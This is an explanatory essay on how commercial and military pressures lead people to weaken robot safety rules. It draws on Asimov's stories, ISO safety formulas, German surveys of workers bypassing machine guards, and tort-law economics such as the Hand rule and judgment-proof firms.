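# Commercial and military pressure to weaken safety rules in robots

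## What is a robot's protective rule, and how can it be weakened?

Robots that work near people have protective rules, which are constraints that designers build in to put people's safety ahead of the robot's task. A factory arm stops when someone opens the gate to its cell. A driverless car brakes for a pedestrian even if braking makes it late. Some armed drones cannot release a weapon until a human operator approves. A rule's protective priority is its rank relative to the robot's other goals, such as obeying orders, finishing the job or avoiding damage to itself. This rank determines what the robot does when the rule conflicts with those goals.

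A robot does no work while a protective rule keeps it still, the sensors and tests the rules require cost money, and an army may think that pausing for human approval gives the enemy time. Manufacturers, their customers and armed forces therefore sometimes have reasons to relax or remove the rules, and the people the rules protect often have no part in the decision. Science-fiction writers described this problem before any industrial robot existed, and their stories are still a good way to learn how it works.

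### Asimov's laws and the missing clause

Isaac Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, a short story set on Mercury, gave his fictional robots three laws. Most readers know them from a later collection, Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950). In substance they run:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must follow human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
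3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Because of the exceptions, human safety takes priority over obedience, and obedience over self-preservation. This ranking is not perfectly rigid, because each law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain that a designer or a careless order can strengthen or weaken.

In "Runaround", the robot Speedy is "as expensive as a battleship", so its maker has strengthened the Third Law to keep it out of danger. An engineer casually orders Speedy to fetch selenium, which leaves the Second Law's pull rather weak. Because there is a hazard at the selenium pool, Speedy's urge to retreat grows as it gets closer. At a certain distance the urge exactly balances the order, and the robot circles the pool there indefinitely. Without the selenium, the engineer and his colleague will die of heat. The company had not changed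 the First Law, but the extra weight it gave to protecting a costly robot helped put people in danger.

Commercial pressure can add protective rules as well as remove them. In the same story, the engineers find some older robots that cannot walk about unless a human rides on their shoulders. One engineer guesses that the makers had been fighting a threatened ban and wanted to convince the public that robots were safe.

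"Little Lost Robot", Asimov's 1947 story, is probably the first detailed account of a customer getting a protective rule weakened. At Hyper Base, a military research station among the asteroids, staff sometimes have to enter a field of gamma rays. A person can stay there for half an hour without harm, but the rays destroy a robot's brain. Yet whenever a technician enters a field, the nearest robot rushes in to drag him out. If the field is very weak, the rescue succeeds and work stops until someone clears the robots away, but if it is a little stronger, the robot collapses on the way and the base loses an expensive machine that is hard to replace.

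Major-general Kallner, who heads the project, says his people tried reasoning with the robots, who answered that a man might forget the time and stay for an hour. His people also pointed out that the robots were risking their own existence, and gave them strict orders to keep out. Neither worked, because self-preservation is only the Third Law and obedience only the Second, and both rank below protecting humans. The robots became a nuisance because the ranking worked as its designers had intended.

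The government had the manufacturer, U.S. Robots, build a few machines with a shorter First Law, "No robot may harm a human being," which left out the clause about inaction. Peter Bogert, the company's mathematician, says the firm agreed because the government offered a fortune and threatened anti-robot legislation if it refused. The government also insisted on secrecy, since its public defence of robots rested on the claim that every one of them had an unbreakable First Law. Nobody told Susan Calvin, the company's head psychologist and the person best placed to check the change. She learns of it only after an irritated physicist tells a modified robot to go lose itself, and the robot obeys by hiding among sixty-two ordinary ones that look identical.

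Bogert thinks the danger slight. The firm had modified the law, he insists, and had not removed it, and nine months had gone by without trouble. He challenges Calvin to name one way in which such a robot could hurt anybody. Her answer goes in steps:

1. The robot holds a heavy weight above a person and lets go. It knows that it is strong and quick enough to snatch the weight back in time. Letting go will therefore harm no one, as far as the robot can tell, and the shortened law allows it.
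2. The weight falls. Gravity is now doing the work, and the robot is no longer acting on the person at all.
3. The robot changes its mind and does not catch the weight. This is inaction, and the deleted clause was the only thing that ruled out harmful inaction.
4. The weight strikes the person. At no step did the robot break the law that remained.

Under the full First Law, step 1 was harmless because step 3 could not happen. The clause sent robots to rescue people from other dangers, such as radiation, and the base wanted to stop these rescues. But it also made a robot see its own risky actions through to a safe end, which nobody at the base seems to have noticed until the clause was gone. Calvin asks Bogert to analyse the whole class of such cases. It is a large class that includes every action that is safe only because the robot will follow it up, such as releasing a brake on a slope or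 opening a valve that somebody must close again.

Bogert calls this "an awful stretch of imagination", and he has a point, although Calvin suspects that he wants to become director. The argument proves that harm is possible but gives no reason to think it likely, and Bogert's own later analysis finds only a very small chance of breakdown, in extreme circumstances. The lost robot does try to attack Calvin when she finds it, which supports her view, but an author can always arrange that. Kallner's change of position is more revealing. At the end he agrees to destroy the remaining modified robots and says the base will make do with normal ones or, if necessary, with none, though he had ruled out both options at the start.

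### Forecasts that nobody would want such laws

In *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (1991), the Canadian novelist Robert J. Sawyer gave two reasons to expect that real robots would never get a First Law. First, developing AI is a business, and businesses, he wrote, are "notoriously uninterested in fundamental safeguards". He cited the tobacco, car and nuclear power industries, which in his account all resisted outside safeguards and never accepted an absolute ban on harming people. Second, armed forces fund a great deal of robotics research and want machines that can harm their enemies, so a general law against harm would defeat their purpose. Sawyer also argued that Asimov's engineers can install the laws because they build a robot's mind all at once, whereas real AI develops gradually, so there is never an obvious moment to declare that a new machine needs safeguards the last one didn't.

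In the *Science* editorial *Robot Ethics*, Sawyer (2007) observed that South Korea, Japan and a European research network were working on ethical guidelines for robots while the United States was not, and suggested that the military purpose of many American robots "may be the reason". Writers sometimes credit the military argument to this editorial, but Sawyer's remark is milder than that argument.

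The commercial claim is too sweeping. Carmakers and nuclear operators now work under detailed safety regulation, even if they once resisted it. No industry could promise never to harm anyone, so refusing to make that promise is weak evidence of indifference to safety. Sawyer's editorial also includes evidence against the claim. A Michigan jury awarded $10 million to the family of the first person killed by a robot, in a 1979 accident, and firms that expect to pay such awards have a reason to keep people safe.

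The British writer David Langford made a similar forecast as a joke in *A Load of Crystal Balls*, a speech to a science-fiction convention in 1985. His robots will not harm "authorized Government personnel" but will kill intruders. They obey authorised people except where an order conflicts with the Third Law, which has them defend themselves with lethal weapons because "a robot is bloody expensive". Langford narrows the group of people whom the First Law protects and puts the robot's survival above obedience. His reason, as with Speedy, is the price of the hardware.

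These sources are all fiction, satire or prediction, so they are not evidence of what firms and armies do. Asimov could choose how his story ended, and Sawyer argued from three analogies without data. Their work does suggest mechanisms to look for.

### What real robots have instead

Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his fascination with robots to *I, Robot*, according to Roger Clarke's analysis of Asimov's Three Laws. But the robots that followed do not run on those laws. To apply the First Law, a robot would have to recognise harm of every kind, foresee it and act in time. In *Beyond Asimov* (2009), the robotics researcher Robin Murphy and the systems engineer David Woods list among the lessons of the stories that no one can assure timely, correct action in all situations.

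Real robots have narrow safety functions, each of which ties one detectable event to one reaction. *The SISTEMA Cookbook 6* (Apfeld, Hauke and Otto, 2015), a guide from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, defines a safety function as a control function that reduces a machine's risk to an acceptable level. According to the guide, the designer should specify the event that triggers the function, the reaction that puts the machine in a safe state, and the dangerous part that has to react. In the hardware, a sensor detects the event, a logic unit interprets the signal, and an actuator carries out the reaction.

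Their running example is a lathe with a safety door. The finished specification is that in automatic mode, opening the front door brings the tool axis to a controlled stop within 800 milliseconds. Writing this rule involves several choices. Cutting the power is the simplest way to stop and works even in a blackout, but heavy parts may coast, so the designer may prefer to brake them under power first. The lathe's motor must then hold its position so the machine doesn't lose its place in the job, and the axis must not restart while the door is open. The designer also has to decide how reliable the whole chain must be, based on how bad an injury would be, how often and how long people are near the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way.

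The protective rules in the robots of interest here mostly have the same shape.

| Protective rule | What triggers it | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person presses a button | Stops all dangerous motion |
| Protective stop | A switch or sensor detects an open gate or a person in a guarded area | Halts, and stays halted until the area is clear |
| Speed and separation monitoring | A person comes within a set distance | Slows or stops, so that it cannot reach the person while moving dangerously |
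| Power and force limiting | Speed or force nears a set limit, or the robot touches something | Stays slow or weak enough for contact to remain below an injury or pain limit |
| Automatic braking | Sensors detect a person or obstacle in a vehicle's path | Brakes |
| Geofence | The machine reaches the edge of a permitted area | Stops, turns back or lands |
| Human authorisation to fire | No operator has approved the target | Holds fire |

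The last row only loosely counts as a robot's protective rule, because the protection comes from a person's judgement and the machine only waits for it. What US officials call an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, so it need not wait for that judgement.

Most of these functions require no understanding of harm. A simple laser scanner can detect an object 1.8 metres away but cannot distinguish a child from a cardboard box. This makes the function predictable and fairly easy to test, but it also guarantees some false stops, in which the robot halts when no one is in danger. Much of the pressure to weaken the rules comes from these false stops.

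### Five ways to weaken a rule

A hypothetical warehouse cart carries shelves and stops when its scanner detects a person within 2 metres. It travels 1.5 metres between detecting the person and coming to a stop. The warehouse operator wants fewer stops or a cheaper cart, and has five ways to get them that reduce safety.

- It can remove the rule. The operator switches the scanner off in aisles that it has marked as robots-only. Cleaners still walk through them at night.
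- It can lower the rule's rank. New software makes the cart finish crossing a junction before it stops, so that it never blocks traffic. The scanner works and the stop still comes, but the task now comes first.
- It can loosen the threshold. The operator moves the trigger from 2 metres to 1. The cart still needs 1.5 metres, so it can now hit a person whom it would have stopped short of.
- It can narrow whom or what the rule covers. The cart stops only for people who wear the company's electronic tag, and a visiting electrician has none.
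- It can cut the checks that make the rule reliable. The operator drops the weekly scanner test. Nothing changes that week. Months later the scanner fails and no one finds out until the cart fails to stop.

An inspector who looked at the cart would quickly catch the first of these. The last is much harder to see because the written rule doesn't change. Checking can also be a bigger part of a safety function than an outsider would guess. For one common design, in which the control system tests itself, Apfeld and colleagues note that the tests may have to run at least 100 times as often as people trigger the function. If workers open a door six times an hour, that means at least 600 tests an hour.

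In "Little Lost Robot", Bogert says, correctly, that the company modified the First Law and did not remove it. But the company had narrowed the law so that it no longer covered harm through inaction. A robot could therefore drop a weight above a person, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then let it fall. A designer can also lower a rule's priority without editing it, by strengthening a competing goal. If a driverless car's software weighs delay against risk, a heavier penalty for delay will make the car take more risks, even if its rules about pedestrians stay the same.

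People other than the manufacturer can also weaken a protective rule. The stop on the lathe door applies only in automatic mode, since a worker setting up the machine may need to move the axis with the door open. Only trained staff therefore have the key to the mode switch. Someone with the key who ran ordinary production in setup mode would remove the protective rule without altering the machine.

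### When a looser setting is not a weakening

Suppose the owner of the warehouse cart fits better brakes, so the cart now stops in half a metre, and then moves the trigger from 2 metres to 1. A person standing in the aisle still has half a metre of spare room, and the cart makes fewer unnecessary stops. This is retuning, a change that removes useless stops without raising the risk. In the third example above, the same change to the setting meant the cart could run someone over. Apfeld and colleagues note that, for a safeguard such as a light curtain, the safe distance and the machine's stopping time depend on each other, so neither figure is much use alone.

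Retuning a protective rule can make people safer. In *Functional safety*, Pilz warns that the incentive to tamper with safety devices grows if designers ignore productivity. Pilz sells safety equipment, so it has a commercial interest, but the point is plausible. Workers who lose an hour a day to false stops may well tape over the sensor, and a more precise rule that they leave alone will protect them better than a strict one that they bypass.

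Hyper Base had a fair complaint of this sort, because its robots' needless rescues were the fictional counterpart of false stops. Retuning the First Law would have let the robots distinguish a safe half-hour in a known field from a dangerous hour, while keeping the inaction clause for everything else. Deleting the clause removed the necessary rescues along with the useless ones.

An outsider can tell whether a firm has retuned a robot or weakened its protective rule by checking whether the robot still makes the stops that prevent collisions. The firm's motive is not a reliable guide, because a firm may retune a robot purely to save money and a well-meaning engineer may weaken one by mistake. The total number of stops isn't enough either. Suppose a robot cart stops 100 times a day, and two of those stops each prevent a collision with a person. New software cuts the total to 20. If the 20 include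 both necessary stops, the operator has retuned the cart. If they include only one, the operator has weakened the rule, and the cart's extra output comes with one collision a day.

Only evidence about harm can distinguish the two, from trials with dummies and from records of near misses and injuries over comparable hours of work before and after the change. This evidence is slow to collect because serious harm is rare, whereas the saving from fewer stops shows up within a week. A standard rule of thumb in statistics is that after *n* trials with no accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. By that rule, Bogert's nine months without an incident were compatible with a rate as high as one every three months. An operator who wanted to show that a retuned cart causes fewer than one injury per million hours would need about three million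 hours without one. A weakening might still be defensible if the added risk is tiny, the gain is large and the people who bear the risk accept it, but then someone has to argue for it as a trade.

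## What do protective rules cost the people who build and run robots?

A firm has to know what a protective rule costs before it can argue for trading away some safety. The price of a laser scanner appears on an invoice, but the costs of slower motion, empty floor space, engineering hours and unnecessary stops are harder to see, and together they may well be higher.

Much of the lost speed and space comes from two formulas in the robot safety standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published them in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. In 2025 it merged the specification into ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the distance formula is now in a mandatory annex, while the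 table of contact limits is in an advisory one.

### How much room a moving robot needs

Under speed and separation monitoring, a robot has to stop before a walking person can reach it. The designer adds up how far the person and the robot can each travel before the robot is still. The designer then adds an allowance, *C*, for sensor error and for how far a hand can intrude before the sensor detects it. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, write the minimum distance as

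*S* = 1.6 × (*t* + *v*/*a*) + *v* × *t* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *C*

Here *v* is the robot's speed, *t* the reaction time of the safety system and *a* the rate at which the robot brakes. The 1.6 is the walking speed, in metres per second, that the standards prescribe unless a sensor measures the person's speed.

Suppose an arm reacts in 0.1 seconds, brakes at 5 m/s² and needs an allowance of 0.2 metres. At 2 m/s it takes 0.4 seconds to brake, so the person has half a second to walk and covers 0.8 metres. The arm moves 0.2 metres before the brakes engage and another 0.4 while they work. With the allowance, the total is 1.6 metres. Lower speeds shrink it:

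| Arm speed (m/s) | Person walks (m) | Arm travels (m) | Allowance (m) | Distance needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

Halving the arm's speed from 2 m/s to 1 m/s nearly halves the required distance, but slowing it further saves less and less. Even an arm that is barely moving needs 0.36 metres, because the person keeps walking while the safety system reacts. Floor area matters more to a factory than distance. If this arm can reach 1 metre in every direction, it needs about 21 square metres of clear floor at 2 m/s and about 11 at 1 m/s, so the owner has to give up either speed or floor space.

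Real stopping times are often longer. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) used a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.43 seconds, so the person's walking alone added 0.85 metres to the required distance. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) took a stopping time of 0.4 seconds from the manual of the UR3, a small arm, and calculated a distance of about 0.8 metres for a speed of only 0.5 m/s.

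Optimistic assumptions can make the required distance look much smaller. In an example from *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a UR10e, a larger collaborative arm, needs only 236 millimetres at 5 m/s, before any allowance for the sensor. The example assumes the arm stops in a tenth of a second and within 50 millimetres. An arm braking steadily from 5 m/s would travel 250 millimetres in that time, which would nearly double the required distance.

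Better sensing can reduce the space that safety rules require around a robot. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), factories usually put a light curtain around the robot and stop it whenever anyone crosses the curtain. If sensors track the person continuously, the robot can restart as soon as the person backs away. Some research systems keep working with someone about 0.2 metres from the arm.

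The safe distance from a person is harder to calculate for humanoids, general-purpose robots of roughly human form. The feasibility study *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance and where it is in its stride, so engineers can only measure the worst case and design for that. A humanoid can also walk towards the person. If it approaches at 1 m/s and takes a second to stop, the gap could close by up to 2.6 metres, compared with 1.6 metres for a fixed machine, where only the person is walking.

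### How fast a robot may move if it can touch someone

Power and force limiting lets a robot work beside people and even bump into them, if it moves slowly enough. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the speed limit by treating a collision as two masses with a spring between them that represents the person's flesh.

1. When a robot of mass *m* hits a body part of mass *M* at speed *v*, the energy that goes into squeezing the flesh is ½*μv*². The reduced mass *μ* is *mM*/(*m* + *M*). The rest of the robot's energy keeps both bodies moving.
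2. A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with force *F* holds energy *F*²/(2*k*).
3. The force peaks when the flesh has absorbed all the squeezing energy. Setting the two expressions equal gives a maximum speed of *F*/√(*μk*), where *F* is now the permitted force.

If an arm's moving parts weigh 20 kilograms and it is holding a 5-kilogram component, the specification counts half the moving weight plus the load, or 15 kilograms. It gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, so *μ* is 15 × 40/55, or 10.9 kilograms. It permits a brief blow to the chest of up to 280 newtons, roughly the weight of a 29-kilogram object. The arm's maximum speed is therefore 280/√(10.9 × 25,000), or about 0.54 m/s.

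An industrial arm behind a fence has no contact limit and commonly moves its tool at 2 m/s or more, about four times the contact-based speed limit in this example. Such a limit can also take away most of the speed that the same arm could otherwise reach. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* lists the UR10e's maximum speed as 5 m/s, more than nine times the limit.

The permitted forces come largely from pain tests. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 regions of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. People tolerate more force in a short impact, so the specification doubles most limits, except those for the face and skull, for contacts lasting under half a second. If the arm could pin someone against a wall, the undoubled limit of 140 newtons would apply and the arm would have to slow to 0.27 m/s.

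A robot's speed limit depends heavily on what information its controller has. For the Panda, a light research arm, Zanella and colleagues calculate an average limit of about 1.5 m/s for an unobstructed blow to the chest, if the controller works out the arm's effective mass in each pose. A controller that cannot detect which part of the body the arm might hit has to use the limit for the face. With the specification's simpler estimate of the arm's mass, that limit is 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if the person could be trapped. An owner who buys a simple system may therefore lose over nine-tenths of the speed that the pain limits would allow.

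However, more precise calculations don't always allow a robot to move faster. Zanella and colleagues find that the specification's estimate of the robot's mass is too low in some poses, which makes the resulting speed limit too high. They also think the specification's formula may understate the danger to someone who cannot recoil.

A slow robot can hold up everyone around it. When a person and a robot take turns on an assembly line, for example, the person ends up waiting. *Robots and COVID-19* (2020) gives the speed of collaborative robots at the time as below 0.25 m/s, compared with up to 1.5 m/s for a human arm.

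### Hardware, testing and delay

A safety function has to keep working when one of its parts fails. For most such functions, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Designers usually reach that level by duplicating the sensors and processors and having each channel check the other, so the owner pays for equipment that adds nothing to output. Designers can also pad a robot so that it can move faster, because softer contact lowers the stiffness *k*. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) found that a version of the speed formula adjusted for padding predicted the safe speeds of two padded arms better than the original.

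The firm then has to show that the system works. The 2025 edition requires integrators, the companies that assemble robots into working cells, to measure the force and pressure of possible contacts with special instruments. Its chapter on the instruction handbook has grown from 10 subsections to 23. Hartmann and colleagues expect longer commissioning and higher engineering costs even for simple installations, which may put some buyers off collaborative robots. They compared the texts of the two editions but did not estimate costs for any projects. They doubt the market as a whole will suffer much, because leading manufacturers already do most of what the new edition requires.

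For its study *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0*, the German applied-research institute Fraunhofer IPA surveyed 203 European automation professionals and interviewed 20 users, integrators and manufacturers. Experts told the institute that, for robots without fences, safety compliance in large companies can take more than 20 per cent of the engineering effort, mostly in assessing and reducing risks. In a separate survey of German integrators, cited by Bajrami and colleagues, 75 per cent said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. Integrators have an interest in saying so, but the two formulas suggest they are right that the standards limit speed.

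Testing also delays when a manufacturer can sell a robot or a factory can use it. A factory that expects a robot to save it $2,000 a week, for example, loses $12,000 if validation takes six weeks longer. This cost is highest for firms that change their products often, because they must repeat part of the assessment whenever they change the safety design.

### False stops

Each time a robot stops unnecessarily, its owner loses the time it takes to halt, restart and get back up to speed. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) measures this loss. The researchers recorded the robot's movements and the positions of nearby workers during the production of ten motors, then replayed the recording under different safety rules. A rule that stopped the robot whenever anything came within 0.2 metres of its work table added 23 per cent to production time. Ten motors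 are a small sample, and the loss would be different in a quieter or busier workshop.

Bajrami and colleagues tried to reduce such stops in two working factories. A large protective field lets the robot move fast, but people only walking past keep setting it off. A small field causes fewer stops, but under the distance formula the robot must move more slowly or brake harder. The best size depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the cell is new. So the researchers mounted a camera, tracked people over several shifts, and replayed their recorded movements against each permissible field to find the one that wasted the least time.

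In one cell they proposed reducing the field from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, and output rose by an average of 9 per cent across the two cells. They call these two-cell results indicative. The quantity they minimise does not include injuries, but every field they consider must first satisfy the distance formula, and a safety engineer reviews the proposal before anyone applies it. This is the kind of retuning the warehouse cart's owner could do after fitting better brakes.

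Other changes do raise the risk. Many sensors give a confidence level that a person is in the way, and the software stops the robot when that level passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false stops, but the robot then misses more real people. Developers of self-driving cars face the same choice when they decide how readily a car should brake.

In a hypothetical example, a robot runs for 10,000 hours and meets two real hazards, each of which would cause $200,000 of harm if the robot failed to stop.

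- **Saving:** the looser threshold avoids 45 false stops at $30 each, which saves the operator $1,350.
- **Expected harm:** it also misses an extra 1 per cent of real hazards. That is 2 × 0.01 × $200,000, or $4,000, and it falls on whoever is hit.

The change does $2,650 more harm than good, but the operator still profits unless liability law or an insurer makes it pay for enough of the harm. As with the warehouse cart, the saving comes long before the harm. The operator avoids a false stop roughly every nine days of continuous running, while an additional missed hazard occurs about once in 500,000 hours, or 57 years for a single robot.

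The answer also depends heavily on the miss rate. If the looser threshold missed only an extra 0.3 per cent of hazards, the expected harm would be $1,200 and the change would be worth making on these figures, although the person hit would still bear the loss. No one could tell 0.3 per cent from 1 per cent by watching one robot.

### Workers who bypass their safeguards

*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study for Germany's statutory accident insurers, examined how often people bypass the safeguards on machines. It collected 940 questionnaires, about 65 per cent of them from the insurers' inspectors and from company safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that nearly 37 per cent of safeguards were out of action, permanently or temporarily. The company specialists, who presumably knew their own plants best, estimated just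 under a third.

The figure is an average of opinions, though later publications often present it as a measured fact. The study also covered metalworking, where inspectors examined mainly machining centres, presses, lathes and milling machines. It is therefore good evidence that people bypass safeguards on a large scale, but weaker evidence of how often they do so on robots.

Of the questionnaire answers about why people bypassed safeguards, 43 per cent were about working faster, coping with time pressure or raising output. Inspectors also filled in a longer form on 202 machines where they had found a bypassed safeguard or staff had pointed one out. About a quarter of the operators said the bypass made the work faster or more productive, and a similar share wanted a better view of what the machine was doing. On some 30 to 40 per cent of the machines where someone had bypassed a safeguard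 for automatic running or for setup, there was no safe way to do the job with the safeguard in place.

Bypassing a safeguard took 12 minutes on average. Staff could usually restore it quickly, but in over two-thirds of cases they left it off during automatic running. Operators rated the resulting danger at 2.5 on a six-point scale, and the inspectors rated it at 4.2. Twenty-seven accidents and 13 near misses had occurred on these machines, though the bypass did not necessarily cause all of them. The company tolerated the practice in nearly 60 per cent of cases. Ten machines had come from the manufacturer with a means of bypassing the safeguard, such as a key or a code.

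The insurers' umbrella organisation repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022 with 839 people, most of them safety professionals. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* estimates that 27.2 per cent of machines had a bypassed safeguard, including 10 per cent where the bypass was permanent. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 37 per cent, because the earlier question was about safeguards rather than machines, and the later survey covered many more industries and recruited people partly through social media. In wood and metal processing, the later estimate was 39.6 per cent of machines. Most respondents, however, believed that bypassing had declined over the previous decade.

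Half of the respondents knew of a manager who had been aware of a bypass. In companies whose managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33 per cent of machines had a bypassed safeguard, compared with 22.9 per cent elsewhere. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news report on the survey, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to bypassed safeguards. That total may be unreliable, because in 2006 the insurers' accident statistics did not record tampering.

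### Safeguards that fit the work

Like Pilz, many safety specialists blame much of this tampering on poor design. *Machine safety* (2012), from the German safety-standards newsletter KANBrief, argues that people often bypass safeguards because the machine gives them no safe way to set it up, adjust it or find a fault. The later survey fits this explanation. Asked when bypassing was most common, 63.3 per cent of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearance, and about half named setup and repair. A mode that let technicians watch the machine move slowly with the door open would remove much of the reason for tampering.

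There is also some evidence that people bypass safeguards less often when the safeguards are less obstructive. In the DGUV survey, 45.4 per cent of respondents said that people frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, such as doors that stop the machine when opened. For devices such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats, the figure was 14.9 per cent, and DGUV says this is because they get in the way less. That may well be true, but a door switch can also be easier to fool. In the earlier study, a common trick was to plug a spare part into the switch so that the machine registered a closed door. Neither survey compared the same machines before and after a redesign, which would be the best test.

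Some redesigns also remove the incentive to bypass safeguards by permitting what workers were already doing. Apfeld and colleagues discuss an official mode for observing the work, in which the machine has almost no technical safeguards beyond a slightly reduced speed and an emergency stop. Such a mode may be safer than an improvised bypass, because the factory can restrict it to trained staff and the machine can return to normal protection afterwards. It still protects workers less than a closed door does, and if a safe mode is slow, workers who are short of time will have a reason to avoid it.

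Even a redesign that saves money can be hard to sell. Bajrami and colleagues found no test customers beyond their two partner companies, despite the 9 per cent gain in output. Companies worried about filming their workers, and the two partners were reluctant to change a safety design that had already passed acceptance tests, because any change meant a new risk assessment. The researchers recommend choosing the protective field while the cell is still being designed.

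## When does it pay a firm to weaken a safeguard?

A firm that knows what a safeguard costs still has to weigh that cost against the harm it prevents. American judges have a well-known method for this, which comes from a case about a shipping accident. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the afternoon before, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand (1947) ruled in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and could therefore recover only two-thirds of the loss from the sinking.

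Hand weighed the burden *B* of preventing an accident against the probability *P* of the accident and the loss *L* it would cause. An owner who skips a precaution is liable if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. Lawyers and economists now call this the Hand rule: a precaution should be taken if it costs less than the harm it prevents on average. Many precautions only reduce a risk, and for those *P* is the reduction in probability.

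### One firm's calculation

Suppose a robot maker can fit a $400 safeguard. Over the robot's life, it would cut the chance of a $5 million injury from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 25,000. If someone is hurt, the maker expects to pay for 30 per cent of the harm. These figures are invented.

| | Everyone together | The maker alone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm without the safeguard | $1,000 | $300 |
| Expected harm with it | $200 | $60 |
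| Saving | $800 | $240 |
| Cost of the safeguard | $400 | $400 |
| Net result of fitting it | $400 gain | $160 loss |

Under the Hand rule, the safeguard is worth twice its price, but a maker that sells 10,000 robots gains $1.6 million by leaving it out. Leaving it out causes an average of 1.6 additional serious injuries, which cost the injured people and those who support them an extra $5.6 million. The maker would fit the safeguard only if it expected to pay for at least half of the harm.

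The maker has no competitor in this example, so competition cannot fully explain missing safeguards. A court that applied the Hand rule correctly would find the maker negligent, but the maker still profits if too few victims sue and win.

### Why firms pay for only part of the harm

Buyers who know that a robot is dangerous can insist on a lower price, but passers-by can't, because they aren't buying it. Harm to passers-by is an externality, a cost that falls on people who have no part in the decision or the sale. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall of more than 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' occupants. People outside the sale can affect a maker's profits only indirectly, through courts, regulators or bad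 publicity.

Victims also have to prove who caused the injury. This is harder with robots because a human operator often shares control with the machine, and either could be at fault. Guerra, Parisi and Pi note in *Liability for robots I* (2022) that no general rule of liability for robot accidents exists and that proposed solutions differ between jurisdictions.

Other firms lose in court but cannot pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish this problem from escaping blame, though economists once treated the two as much the same. The difference affects the remedy. If victims prove their case only 30 per cent of the time, a court could in principle restore the firm's incentive to take care by multiplying damages by 3.3, but this would have no effect on a firm that has already lost all it owns.

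In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) analysed judgment-proof firms, which have too few assets to pay what a court awards. A firm with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because $30,000 is all it can lose. Such firms take too little care and enter businesses they should have stayed out of.

Suppose a small company owns one robot and has $1 million in assets, and the law makes it pay for any injury the robot causes, however careful the company was. The $400 safeguard lowers its chance of losing that $1 million by 0.016 percentage points, which is worth $160, so the company won't buy it. It would need $2.5 million in assets for the safeguard to pay for itself. Under a negligence rule, a company that has taken proper care owes nothing, so the safeguard would remove its whole 1-in-5,000 chance of having to pay. The company would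 buy the safeguard once it had $2 million in assets. Shavell proves that, in general, poor firms underinvest in care under both rules, but the problem is less severe under negligence.

Under a negligence rule, a manufacturer that already meets the required standard does not reduce its liability by inventing something safer. In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) therefore propose that manufacturers pay for accidents in which neither the operator nor the victim was negligent.

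Insurance is only a limited remedy. If the party with $30,000 buys full cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of its premium pays for losses it would never have borne itself, so it may sensibly go without. When a firm does insure, the effect on safety depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer can easily verify that a company has installed a safety device and lower its premium. It is much harder to tell how well the company trains its staff, and cover then weakens the company's reason to train them. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reaches a similar conclusion about compulsory insurance. For the warehouse cart, an insurer could easily confirm that the scanner is there, but not that somebody tests it every week.

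### Adding a competitor

Suppose two firms sell similar robots, and each decides whether to keep a safeguard that slows its product. The table gives invented yearly profits in millions of dollars, with firm A's first.

| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | 10, 10 | 5, 14 |
| **A drops it** | 14, 5 | 8, 8 |

If B keeps its safeguard, A earns 14 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping it. If B drops its safeguard, A earns 8 by dropping its own and 5 by keeping it. A therefore earns more by dropping the safeguard whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop it and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept it. This is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor cuts safety because the others might, leaving all of them less safe than they would prefer. The table leaves out the harm to people the robots injure.

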